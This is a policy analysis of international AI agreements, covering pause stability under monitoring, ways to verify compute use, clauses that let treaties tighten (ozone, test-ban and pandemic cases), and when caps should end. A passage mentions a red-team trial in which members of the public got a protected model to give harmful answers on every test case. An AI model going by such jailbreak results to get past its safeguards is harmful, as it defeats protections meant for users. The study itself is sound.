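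A two-month delay shortens the agreement by eight months, which is a strong reason to decide on the response before anyone cheats. Faster growth in computing power would also shorten it. If computing power doubled every three months, the pause could hold only until month 10.9. By the same logic, a treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would remove this time limit. This further supports the clause in Plan A to destroy chips added since the deal began, though destroying them after a breakdown would be too late to help against a secret programme that had already used them.

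Closely matched rivals have less time to detect cheating. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was still six months behind, it could initially catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. In the main example, the countries would refuse to pay for that. If monitoring cost half as much, they could start a pause, because the critical window would be 3.45 months, which is shorter than the 4.4 months the follower would need.

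The agreement lasts longer if it is worth more to its members. Gan considers a term under which both countries do the same amount of safety research during the pause and verify it. In the simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe under a 36-month pause by about a third. In the game, that lower risk extends the pause to month 25.5, because the countries gain more from cooperating and are less tempted to cheat.

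Gan counts only the money and effort that monitoring takes, not the danger that Coe and Vaynman describe. To include that danger, suppose that opening its sites to inspectors reduces each country's security by 0.3 units, whatever happens later. That leaves only 1.2 of the 1.5 units to cover monitoring, so the critical window rises to about 8.6 months and the pause can hold only until about month 12. A loss of more than 0.64 units would rule out the pause from the first day. A device that protects secrets could therefore help an agreement as much as reducing the money and effort that inspection takes.

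### What deterrence leaves uncovered

When monitoring is just good enough to deter a breakout, a country that attempts one anyway still succeeds 68 percent of the time. Gan's lower limit is therefore much weaker than Nitze's standard. It makes cheating unattractive to a government that has the payoffs in the table and calculates correctly, but a government that values control at 6 units instead of 4, or overestimates its ability to hide, may still cheat.

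Cutting a first-day breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would take 0.19 findings a month, more than three times what the countries are willing to buy. Even if they spent their whole gain on monitoring, a breakout that began on the first day would succeed about half the time. The price of monitoring would have to fall by about 70 percent for them to reach 10 percent within their budget. Anyone who thinks one successful breakout could end humanity should first decide what chance of success to tolerate, then work out what it would cost to achieve.

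Deterrence also assumes that the victim would restart its programme. In the main example it would, because its payoff is 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting. Gan also tries the much higher risks from a simulation of AI development, in which a race ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. At those odds, the leader would rather let the follower win than race it, so the risk of discovery doesn't deter the follower from cheating. Restarting becomes a credible threat only after about six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the pause can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

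The outcome is no better if AI is much safer. When full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk, avoiding a race is worth less to both countries, and they will pay for enough monitoring only until month 0.1. These results matter more than the 18.9-month date, which depends heavily on numbers nobody has measured. They suggest a judge should ask separately whether the parties would pay for the checks and whether they would act on what the checks found.

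### Does a temporary lead decide anything?

The calculation treats a breakout as successful once the follower overtakes the paused leader, but Gan finds that the simulation does not support this assumption. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months, the follower gets ahead but then has nobody to copy, and its own research runs at only 13 percent of the leader's pace. The leader restarts on schedule and is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

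If all that matters is who reaches superintelligence first, the follower gains nothing decisive by cheating, and the payoff of 3.2 is too high. The pause would then be easier to keep than Gan's date implies. The assumption behind that payoff is reasonable if a country could use a brief lead to disable its rival's data centres or penetrate its military networks. The cyberattacks that AI agents carried out in 2026 make it more plausible that models short of superintelligence could do such damage, but breaking into a company falls far short of disabling a rival state's AI programme.

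If two countries have equal models and equal computing power, either would be ahead after a day of cheating, so overtaking is not a meaningful test. Gan instead asks how large a lead would be decisive. In the main example, if a decisive lead is equivalent to six months of full-speed progress, no pause can hold. If it is 12 months, the pause can hold until month 12.4, and if it is 18, until month 22.8. The same question applies to cheating by the leader. Gan gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond, but if growing computing power shortened that window too, the month until which the pause can hold could fall from 18.9 to 12.4.

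People who disagree about a pause may therefore be disagreeing about what a lead is good for. Evidence on this would help someone judging an agreement more than another estimate of the gap between American and Chinese models. For example, experiments could show how much a model six months ahead adds to an attack on well-defended computer systems.

### When only one country slows down

A government that doubts any rival's promise may consider domestic rules instead, but in Gan's simulation some of these make the world less safe. When both countries race, the chance of a global catastrophe is 80 percent. One rule slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling. If one ignores the follower, this lowers the risk from the leader's own programme from 75 to 65 percent, but with the follower racing, the global risk rises to 97 percent. Another rule makes researchers work with a model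 some months old. It lowers the leader's own risk to 68 percent but raises the global risk to 87 percent.

Both rules restrict development mostly at the end, when the models are strongest. The follower then catches up with the leader, and two dangerous programmes run at the same time. Rules that spread the delay more evenly do better. If the leader gives 5 percent of its computing power to research on stronger models and 25 percent to safety throughout, the global risk falls to 41 percent. A 12-month pause by the leader alone, with safety research, lowers it to 29 percent.

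These figures assume that the first country to finish ends the danger from the other, perhaps by intervening to stop its programme. Without that assumption, the risk of catastrophe is 99 percent in the race, 99 percent under the risk ceiling and 97 percent under the rule on older models. The two rules then barely help, but they no longer make things worse. The 12-month pause still leaves a 94 percent risk. Whether one-sided rules backfire therefore depends on what the winner would do, but in either case they do not remove the danger from the rival.

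### What inspectors could check in 2026

Gan's monitoring rate is an abstract number, and in practice somebody would have to do the monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into keeping known chips within the rules, tracking new chips from the factory and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two tasks to be technically feasible. Inspectors can have the power cut at a known site as a last resort, and few factories make advanced chips. Verification is weakest at finding hidden chips.

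Epoch AI has used public records to trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million untraced. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is, however. Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15 percent of the chips, though it was not meant to include small sites.

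Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, because their cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. One automatic classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The next table compares how visible a cluster is with how long it would need for a forbidden training run. The times are scaled from the MIRI draft's estimate of two years for 16 chips.

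| Hidden H100 chips | What an observer outside would see | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling towers on a small building | 1 day | 3 years |
| 100,000 | A very large site, difficult to hide | 3 hours | 4 months |

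A thousand hidden chips could exceed the MIRI ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 12 days, before most inspections could begin. But a run of that size would not by itself give anyone a decisive lead, since developers passed that level years ago. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the ceiling at 10²⁷ FLOP, and a cheater who wanted to finish a run that large quickly would need a site that is hard to conceal. Present methods are therefore better by Nitze's standard than the first column of times suggests.

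Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out that a state could hide 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Because they rely on public research, they may overestimate or underestimate what intelligence agencies can detect. Better algorithms also make small clusters more dangerous. After four years of progress at the rate the MIRI draft cites, 10,000 chips could match in about two weeks what a 10²⁷ FLOP training run achieves today.

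At known sites, governments can borrow inspection methods from arms control. Under New START, a treaty on American and Russian nuclear weapons that expired in February 2026, each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, and Ifft reported in 2014 that both were using their full quotas. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), the host has to agree to every part of a visit, and inspectors see only what is happening that day. A training run lasts for months and leaves no debris, so AI inspectors would need a permanent presence or reliable records between visits.

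Cloud companies already keep some of those records, including how many chips each customer uses, for how long and with how much power. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 methods by how close they are to use. Software can recognise AI training from such records with 95 percent accuracy when the operator cooperates, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who does not. Ansari also found that the European Union, the United States and Britain all relied on developers' own figures for training compute and had no independent technical way to check them.

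The methods that a treaty needs most are the least developed. One is a tamper-resistant meter on each chip that counts its calculations. Current chips have counters, but manufacturers designed them to find faults. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop a secure version, and four more years to get it into enough data centres. Even if they had started in April 2026, a treaty could not rely on such meters before late 2031.

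Monitoring a data centre's traffic could reveal cheating sooner. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a device that would sit on every cable into and out of the site and make a digital fingerprint of all the data that passes. The inspecting country would receive only the fingerprints. It could later ask the operator to submit the matching data to a secure facility, which would check the data without showing it to the inspectors. This would avoid the problem that Coe and Vaynman identified, at least for the contents of the work. Cankaya and colleagues think a small team could build a demonstration in a few months, but nobody has yet tested the full design. It would also work only if someone guarded the building against other connections.

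Hardware checks cannot show whether a model is dangerous. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with the 1987 missile treaty. Inspectors under that treaty measured neutrons from the warheads to distinguish banned missiles from permitted ones that looked the same from outside. No comparable measurement can show experts from two rival countries that a model will not cause harm. A limit on chips or training is therefore easier to verify than a promise that a model is safe.

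In 2026, an agreement could rely on declared sites, resident inspectors, chip sales records and satellites. Together, these might catch a very large secret programme within months. An agreement that depends on chip meters or traffic monitors should state what the parties may do before these exist and who pays to develop them.

### Promises that need few checks

Many useful promises can be checked without entering a data centre. If a company promises outside testers 90 days with each new model before releasing it, the testers can count the days between receiving the model and its public release. Satellite images can show whether a government has broken a promise not to build data centres above a certain size, provided the limit is well above 10 megawatts.

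Other promises need few checks because cheating brings little advantage. One example is the pact to warn a rival about runaway AI systems. A government that stayed silent would gain no lead, and it would probably be embarrassed when the victim traced the attack. Fujimoto and Benz recommend such confidence-building measures for military AI because they think it may be too early to negotiate limits.

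A promise can also be safe without checks if each side would keep it regardless of what the other does, as with the American and Chinese statements on human control of nuclear weapons. The United States was in a similar position with the 1972 ban on biological weapons.

Someone judging an agreement can sort its clauses by asking what a party would lose if it obeyed a clause for a year while its rival secretly broke it. If the clause requires warnings or outside testing, the party may suffer some embarrassment or lose a few weeks of sales. If the clause bans training more powerful models, the party may lose its whole lead, so the ban should not take effect until the inspectors are in place.

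## First step or stopping point

Supporters of a weak agreement often say that it will lead to a stronger one. If they are right, evaluators should credit the weak agreement with part of what the stronger one would achieve, but if it prevents a stronger agreement, they should count that loss against it.

### How agreements grow and how they stall

Suppose developers adopt a pact that requires 90 days of outside testing before release. A permanent office set up to run it would soon learn where the rules fail and could draft better ones. After two years, governments could argue from a shared set of test results instead of each company's own claims. Testing firms would form to do the work and would lobby for more tests. Companies that had built 90 days into their schedules might also find the move to 120 days easier than the earlier move from 30 to 90.

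The same pact could also go no further. Voters who hear that outsiders now test every model may stop worrying about AI. Ninety days may become the maximum, because a company asked for more can reply that it already meets the agreed standard. If the pact covers only public release, developers will fight any attempt to extend it to the models they use internally.

These forces usually act at the same time, so general arguments cannot show which will be stronger. Past cases help, especially that of a group of chemicals that governments restricted twice, with opposite results.

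### From spray cans to the Montreal Protocol

Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. In 1974, two chemists suggested that CFCs destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, describe the American response. Consumer-goods companies began to drop CFC sprays in 1975, and federal agencies proposed to phase out nonessential ones. Public interest faded once the sprays were gone. In 1980, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the rules to other uses, but pressure to do so soon weakened. By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than made up for the decline in sprays.

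The spray-can rules were one of several causes of the delay. They had dealt with the use the public knew best, and the campaign for wider limits weakened. New studies also lowered the forecast ozone loss from 10–15 percent to 2–4 percent, and the Reagan administration disliked further regulation.

Pressure returned in 1985, when British scientists discovered a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Two years later, governments signed the Montreal Protocol. The original text, *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1988), froze each country's CFC consumption at its 1986 level. It then required cuts of 20 percent from mid-1993 and 50 percent from mid-1998. Developing countries that used few CFCs could delay these limits by ten years.

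The protocol was clearly a partial agreement. EPA officials said at the time that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Downs and colleagues later cited it as an example of a shallow treaty.

The parties then tightened the Montreal Protocol quickly. In London in 1990, they agreed that industrial countries would phase out the most damaging chemicals by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the date for CFCs forward to 1996. NOAA, the American government's atmospheric agency, compares the projected effects in *Are there controls on the production of ozone-depleting substances?* The 1987 and 1990 terms would only have slowed the growth of ozone-destroying gases in the stratosphere, and the Copenhagen terms were the first projected to reduce them. The 1987 text was inadequate, as a critic could have said at the time, but the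 parties had corrected it by 1992.

### Why the parties could tighten it so fast

The protocol required the parties to assess its limits in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with the help of expert panels. UNEP, the UN Environment Programme, reports that the parties endorsed the panels at their first meeting in 1989. Once the experts had reported, the parties could change the limits by a procedure called adjustment:

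1. The secretariat sent out each proposal at least six months before a meeting.
2. The parties tried to reach consensus.
3. If they failed, a two-thirds majority could decide, provided that it represented at least half of the parties' total consumption.
4. The decision bound every party, including those that had voted against it, and normally took effect six months after official notice.

The London adjustments passed on 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). No parliament had to ratify them. Adding new chemicals was slower because it required an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

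The parties also changed the voting rule in London. The present text, *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), replaces the consumption-based test with separate majorities of developing countries and of the rest. This gave each group a veto, which in principle made it harder to tighten the controls, but it also gave poorer countries a reason to trust a procedure that could bind them against their will.

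One cut, the 50 percent limit, would apply automatically from 1998 unless two-thirds of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Opponents therefore had to build a large coalition to stop it.

The protocol's trade measures put growing pressure on countries outside it. Members had to ban imports of the listed chemicals from non-members within a year of the protocol's entry into force. From 1993, any of these chemicals that a member exported to a non-member counted towards the exporter's consumption limit. Each new member therefore left outsiders with fewer customers and suppliers.

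Industry's interests changed as well. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but they were too toxic or too expensive, and it stopped funding the research in the early 1980s. In 1986 it announced that it could supply alternatives in volume in roughly five years if someone provided the incentives (*DuPont Position Statement on the Chlorofluorocarbon/Ozone/Greenhouse Issues*, 1986). CFCs earned little by then, while forecasters expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much. Customers would pay that only if governments restricted the cheaper product. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that this is why DuPont backed international limits. They add that producers saw a freeze as the first step towards a phase-out, since customers in growing markets would not stay with a product that might run short. The agreement also drew in small firms,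 one of which was developing a new solvent, according to The Scientist's *Can Chemists Save The World From Chemists?*

The protocol's procedure deserves only part of the credit, because the science became more certain after 1987 and governments would probably have acted on it under any treaty. But the procedure let them turn new findings into binding limits within months, and the first limits helped create the market for substitutes that made later limits affordable.

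New industries can also become obstacles. DuPont wanted a transition of 20 to 30 years, while the EPA wanted ten. Some of the substitutes still damaged the ozone layer, though much less than CFCs, and the parties had to phase those out too. Others did not damage the ozone layer but warmed the climate, and the parties did not agree to limit them until 2016.

Frontier AI has no obvious equivalent of a substitute chemical. The companies most likely to gain from stricter rules are those that sell testing, security or monitoring equipment, and perhaps a developer that is already better at safety than its rivals. These companies are either much smaller than the businesses the rules would restrict or have mixed interests, so anyone judging a partial agreement should expect less help from industry than the ozone negotiators had.

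### The Partial Test Ban Treaty

In August 1963, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests as long as no radioactive debris crossed a border. The three countries stopped the banned tests, but France and China did not join the treaty and tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively. The Americans and Soviets carried out more than a thousand further tests underground.

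A comprehensive ban did not open for signature until 1996. It can enter into force only when 44 named countries have ratified it, and several of them, including the United States and China, have not, so it is still not in force. When a minimum-participation clause names too many countries, each one can hold up all the others. Most nuclear powers stopped testing in the 1990s anyway.

Critics of the 1963 treaty argue that it removed the pressure for a full ban. Fallout had frightened people because radioactive strontium was turning up in milk and children's teeth. Underground tests gave the public little to see or fear, although they served much the same military purpose. The treaty also strengthened the people who wanted to keep testing. President Kennedy promised a vigorous underground programme to win over the military and the Senate, and the weapons laboratories had good reason to defend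 that programme afterwards.

Supporters reply that no full ban was available in 1963. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory to check suspicious tremors, but the Soviets would accept no more than three. Without the partial treaty, the three countries might have gone on testing in the atmosphere, which would have caused cancers. The war in Vietnam and other events also drew attention away from testing.

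The reply is convincing about 1963 but weaker about the decades that followed. Seismologists became much better at detecting underground explosions, which weakened the main technical objection to a full ban. But the treaty set no date by which governments had to reconsider the exemption. It also gave each of the three original parties a veto over amendments. When other members called a conference in 1991 to turn the treaty into a comprehensive ban, American and British opposition was enough to stop them.

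The treaty was therefore worth signing for the fallout it prevented, but nobody should have counted much on it expanding. An AI agreement that covered only public release could stall for the same reasons, since the public would see fewer accidents and developers would defend the exemption for internal use.

### The Pandemic Agreement

The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 but left its central bargain for a later annex. Under this bargain, countries would quickly share samples and genetic data of dangerous pathogens and receive a fair share of the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. Countries cannot sign or ratify the agreement until the annex is complete, according to Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026). The rest of the text therefore has no legal force either.

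The annex was still unfinished in late November 2026. Negotiators did not finish it in time for the WHO's annual assembly in May and asked for up to another year. Boursorama's *Des "progrès" en vue de finaliser l'accord de l'OMS sur les pandémies* (2026) reports that their ninth round of talks ended on 13 November with "significant progress" but no final text, and that three more rounds are due between January and March. Negotiators now aim to finish by May 2027.

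The two sides disagree about what countries should get for sharing pathogens. Developed countries want users to have anonymous access to genetic sequences, according to the Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing*. Anonymity would make it hard to establish who owes anything in return. African countries insist that access and benefits are inseparable. Under their proposal, pathogen materials and data would stay with countries or regions, and manufacturers would have to sign a benefit-sharing contract with the WHO to use them (Cullinan, 2026, *Seasoned French Diplomat Returns To Lead Pandemic Annex Talks*).

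The WHO's head, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, has urged negotiators to accept a workable system that they can strengthen later. Some delegations saw no reason to rush when so much was at stake, according to *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026).

Tying signature to the annex protects poorer countries from one kind of stopping point, because richer countries cannot secure the parts they like and then let the annex lapse. But until the annex is agreed, even the uncontroversial parts protect nobody. Deferring the annex may also have made it harder to negotiate, because the two sides had already settled most of the other issues on which they could have traded concessions.

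If negotiators on AI cannot agree on a permanent compute ceiling, they could avoid part of this problem by putting a provisional one in force while they continue to talk. Each side would get some protection immediately, and the side that disliked the provisional figure would have a reason to finish the negotiations.

### Clauses that help an agreement grow

A strengthening clause is a term that provides for tightening an agreement later. The table compares the three agreements on strengthening clauses and on the conditions that helped or hindered tightening.

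| | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban Treaty | Pandemic Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry into force | 1989, under two years after signing | 1963, two months after signing | Not yet |
| First date set for revisiting the terms | 1990 | None | May 2026 for the annex, now May 2027 |
| Who could block tightening | Over a third of the parties, or those with over half of consumption | Any of the three original parties | Any sizeable group, while members seek consensus |
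| Who assessed the problem for the parties | Standing expert panels | No treaty body | No treaty body yet |
| Industry that would profit from tightening | Makers of substitutes | None of any size | None of any size |
| Next major step | 1990 | 1996, still not in force | Annex under negotiation |

A scheduled review is the easiest strengthening clause to obtain, but reviews have to be frequent enough for the speed of the problem. Reviews every four years worked for chemicals that build up slowly. At the rate of algorithmic progress that the MIRI draft cites, a compute ceiling left unrevised for four years becomes 81 times too generous. Revising it every year would keep the error within a factor of three.

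A review achieves little if every party must agree to act on it. Suppose ten parties each have an independent 90 percent chance of supporting a tighter limit. All ten will agree only 35 percent of the time, but at least seven will agree 99 percent of the time. Real governments influence one another, so the difference is usually smaller. Still, the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye closed without an overarching deal because almost 200 countries could not reach consensus, according to allAfrica's *COP31 Ends Without Global Climate Agreement* (2026).

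An automatic trigger can help a pact between only the United States and China, but majority voting cannot, because each country would still have a veto. For example, the two could agree that a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP will fall by two-thirds every year unless both vote to stop it. Neither could then keep the limit loose by refusing to negotiate. The Montreal Protocol's 50 percent cut worked the same way, though with many more parties.

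The parties also need a body that measures the problem and reports to all of them. Without one, each government brings its own figures to the review and can dispute the others'. The body can be advisory. The ozone panels had no power to set limits, but the parties had to base their adjustments to the limits on the panels' regular assessments.

Finally, the agreement should not stop members from going further alone. The Montreal Protocol expressly allows parties to adopt stricter measures. An AI pact might forbid them, for instance by promising companies that no member will require more than 90 days of testing. Companies would like the certainty, but the first step would then also be the legal limit, and no member could try a stricter rule and show the others that it worked.

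These clauses can reduce membership, because a government that fears being outvoted may refuse to join, and one that dislikes an automatic cut may leave when it takes effect. The clauses also partly reflect what the parties already want. Governments that expect to tighten an agreement are more likely to write a procedure for doing so, just as von Stein found that states tended to lift their payment restrictions before they promised to. We can't tell from three cases how much of Montreal's growth came from its clauses and how much from cheap substitutes and alarming science. This matters less to someone who only needs to predict whether an agreement will grow, because the clauses are useful evidence either way. Their absence is especially informative when a negotiator says the agreement is only a beginning but will not put a date for the next step in the text.

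### When the limits should end

An agreement with a fixed term can expire even if it has developed well. New START had a ten-year term and allowed one extension of up to five years, so it expired in February 2026, although the United States and Russia still had the weapons it was meant to limit.

An agreement can also remain in force after the reason for it has gone. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that the Soviet Union no longer existed and that the treaty prevented it from defending itself against terrorists and hostile smaller states. Others thought the treaty was still useful. A cap on AI that remained after researchers had made powerful systems safe would needlessly delay medicines and other benefits.

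Any fixed expiry date risks ending an agreement while the danger remains or keeping it in force after the danger has ended. Suppose there is a 15 percent chance each year that the danger ends. A five-year agreement would then have a 44 percent chance of expiring too early, and on average about 1.3 of its years would be unnecessary. A ten-year agreement would have a 20 percent chance of expiring too early, but on average about 4.6 of its years would be unnecessary.

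Finke examined this problem in July 2026 for a cap on training compute. None of the treaties in the paper's survey state what would have to be true for the restrictions to end altogether. They mostly cover what happens when a state wants to leave before the goal is met. Finke therefore looks for relaxation conditions, meaning conditions under which the parties would raise the cap, and judges them by four criteria:

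- **Accuracy:** whether the condition tracks the real danger, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to keep the limits in place.
- **Verifiability:** whether everyone can tell that the condition has been met.
- **Preservation of sovereignty:** whether states keep enough freedom to act if their view of the risks changes.
- **Precedent:** whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties.

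Finke suggests giving accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, and grades the candidates as follows.

| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the limits stay | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| A fixed period ends | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state withdraws over extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
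| No AI-related incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's defences have progressed enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| The parties specify the condition later | Not graded | Not graded | High | Medium |

(The paper's text puts precedent for the first option at low, not medium.)

Finke does not add up the grades, but doing so shows that the ranking depends on the weights. If low, medium and high count as 1, 2 and 3, and the criteria have weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 in Finke's order, progress in safety and defences comes first with 23 points, followed by the absence of incidents with 21 and a fixed period with 19. With equal weights, the fixed period comes first. A government that doubts the danger, and so cares less about accuracy, will therefore tend to prefer a fixed period.

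The most accurate condition is also hard to write down. An expert council could estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent the council's power over them. A technical test is more definite but can mislead. In a trial Finke describes, testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful answers, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days.

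The absence of incidents is easier to observe, but an accident-free period under a cap is little evidence of what would happen without the cap. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also deliberately cause an incident. A global project would let its members slow down together, but any country whose participation was essential could keep the limits in force by staying out.

Finke recommends combining several of these. The cap would last five years, while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe harm to society. If the parties could not agree on them in time, they could extend the cap by two years or end it. A state could also withdraw over extraordinary events, with four months' notice.

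Putting the cap in force first is a clear improvement on the Pandemic Agreement, under which everything waits for the missing annex. But five years may be too long to wait for the checks. In Gan's main example, the parties could afford enough monitoring to deter cheating for less than 19 months, unless they also stopped computing power from growing.

The larger weakness is that the cap expires after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. A government that wants to resume development only has to reject every proposed condition until then. If the cap instead stayed in place until the parties agreed on conditions, that government would have a reason to negotiate seriously. But another government might then refuse to agree in order to hold a rival back, and the cap could outlast the danger. As a partial remedy, Finke mentions letting a named group of signatories approve the next phase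 without the rest.

Whether a cap should continue or expire by default should depend on which mistake the parties could correct. If they keep a cap too long, they can still get most of the lost benefits later. If they end it too soon and someone builds a system that nobody can control, they may not get another chance. Someone assessing the agreement who takes that danger seriously should therefore ask for a cap that continues unless the parties agree to relax it, and accept an expiry date only if the alternative is no cap.

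## Accept, hold out or refuse

The tests so far give separate results, and somebody still has to turn them into a decision. The same offer may change conduct a good deal, leave out one important country, depend on inspectors nobody has hired yet, and contain a useful review clause.

### Minimum conditions or a score

One method is to list minimum conditions and reject any offer that fails one of them. This stops a negotiator from using an offer's other merits to excuse a serious defect. But a judge with a long list will reject good agreements by mistake. If the judge has a 10 percent chance of wrongly failing a good agreement on each condition, and the errors are independent, the judge will reject 27 percent of good agreements with three conditions and 72 percent with twelve. The method also treats a near miss as a complete failure. An offer that covers 75 percent of an activity fails a 76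 percent requirement, even if the requirement is based on a guess about leakage.

The other method is to score the offer on each test and take a weighted average. Here are two invented offers, scored out of ten with equal weights.

| Offer | Depth | Coverage | Checks | Room to grow | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict training ban, no inspectors | 9 | 9 | 0 | 9 | 6.75 |
| Looser training ban, with inspectors | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

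The strict ban gets the higher total, although a country that obeyed it while a rival trained in secret could lose its whole lead. Its high marks for depth and coverage are for what the parties promise, so they cannot make up for the lack of any way to tell whether the parties comply. The looser ban gets the higher total only if checks count for more than a third of it, and a judge who already favours one ban can choose a weight that makes it win. Multiplying the marks would correctly give the strict ban zero, but it would also give zero to a pact to warn a rival about runaway AI systems, even though such a pact needs hardly any checks.

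Checking an agreement against a short list of minimum conditions and then scoring it avoids the worst faults of using either method alone. The list should cover only defects that the agreement's other merits cannot offset and that the parties could not repair later. For a ban on training, members must be able to detect a breakout and respond in time, but a warning pact does not need that condition. Poor coverage belongs on the list if work that moved to non-member countries could cause a disaster before more countries joined. If the move would only make the agreement less effective, poor coverage should lower the score instead.

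### The rule for holding out

An offer can pass every condition, score well and still be the wrong one to accept, because refusing it might bring something better. A judge can compare the two choices with six quantities:

- *P*, the value of the partial agreement
- *S*, the value of a strong agreement
- *N*, the value of no agreement
- *r*, the chance that the parties later strengthen the partial agreement into the strong one
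- *q*, the chance that refusal brings the strong one
- *D*, the cost of the delay while the judge holds out

Accepting is better when:

(1 − *r*)*P* + *rS* > *qS* + (1 − *q*)*N* − *D*

A judge can estimate *P* from the tests of depth, distance, coverage and verification, but an agreement half as strong as the ideal doesn't necessarily bring half the benefit. The best evidence for *r* is the strengthening clauses from the last section.

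Suppose *P* is 20, *S* is 100, *N* is 0, *q* is 30 percent and *D* is 5. Refusing and holding out is then worth 30 − 5 = 25. If *r* is 20 percent, accepting is worth 16 + 20 = 36, and the judge should accept. If *r* is 5 percent, accepting is worth 19 + 5 = 24, and holding out is slightly better. The two choices are equal when *r* is 6.25 percent. The next table changes one or two assumptions at a time.

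| Assumptions | Accept, if *r* is 5% | Accept, if *r* is 20% | Refuse | Break-even *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **As above** | **24** | **36** | **25** | **6.25%** |
| The partial agreement does harm (*P* = −10) | −4.5 | 12 | 25 | about 32% |
| Delay costs more (*D* = 15) | 24 | 36 | 15 | none: always accept |
| Refusal is more promising (*q* = 50%) | 24 | 36 | 45 | about 31% |
| Both of the last two | 24 | 36 | 35 | about 19% |

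If the partial agreement is better than nothing, holding out can be right only when refusal makes a strong agreement more likely than acceptance does. Anyone who recommends refusal should be able to explain why the other side would offer more to someone who walked away than to a partner of two years. With the values in the first row, *q* has to exceed 41 percent if *r* is 20 percent, so a slightly higher *q* is not enough.

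By this rule, even a harmful agreement can be worth accepting if the chance of strengthening it is above about 32 percent. That is reasonable when the harm is temporary, such as a year in which some work moves to careless developers. But it would be reckless if the harm could be a successful breakout, because the parties might never get to strengthen the agreement. The minimum conditions should therefore rule out defects that nobody could repair.

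Fast progress in AI raises *D*, because negotiators who hold out for two years will have far more chips to control, and people will have downloaded more models that nobody can recall.

Incidents may raise *q*, because a frightened government may accept limits that it refused the year before. But fear also helps governments that have already signed to tighten their agreement, as it did after the ozone hole was discovered. If an accident raised *q* from 30 to 50 percent and *r* from 20 to 40 percent, accepting would still be better, by 52 to 45. Expecting an accident is a reason to hold out only if the accident would help governments outside an agreement more than it would help those in an agreement that has a procedure for tightening it.

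The rule leaves out the chance that the same offer comes back. Suppose refusal brings the strong agreement 30 percent of the time, the same offer 40 percent of the time and no agreement the other 30 percent, and the parties would be as likely to strengthen the returning offer as the present one. The break-even *r* then rises from 6.25 to about 27 percent. People who hold out often assume that the present offer will still be available, so the chance of its return deserves as much scrutiny as *q*.

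The rule also assumes that a refusal would stop the agreement. If the others would go ahead anyway, the refuser mostly gives up its influence over how they run it.

### The cluster-munitions protocol of 2011

Cluster munitions are bombs, rockets or shells that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Many of the smaller explosives fail to go off and can kill people who find them years later. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions bans the use, production, transfer and stockpiling of these weapons, but the major producers did not sign it. In November 2011, at a conference in Geneva, the United States and other producers backed a weaker text. It would have been a protocol to a 1980 treaty on conventional weapons, which both the producers and supporters of the ban had joined.

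Arms Control Today's *Cluster Munitions Protocol Fails* reports that the draft would have banned munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. For 12 years after ratifying, countries could have kept using newer munitions that did not meet its safety standards. Adoption required consensus, so a determined minority could block it.

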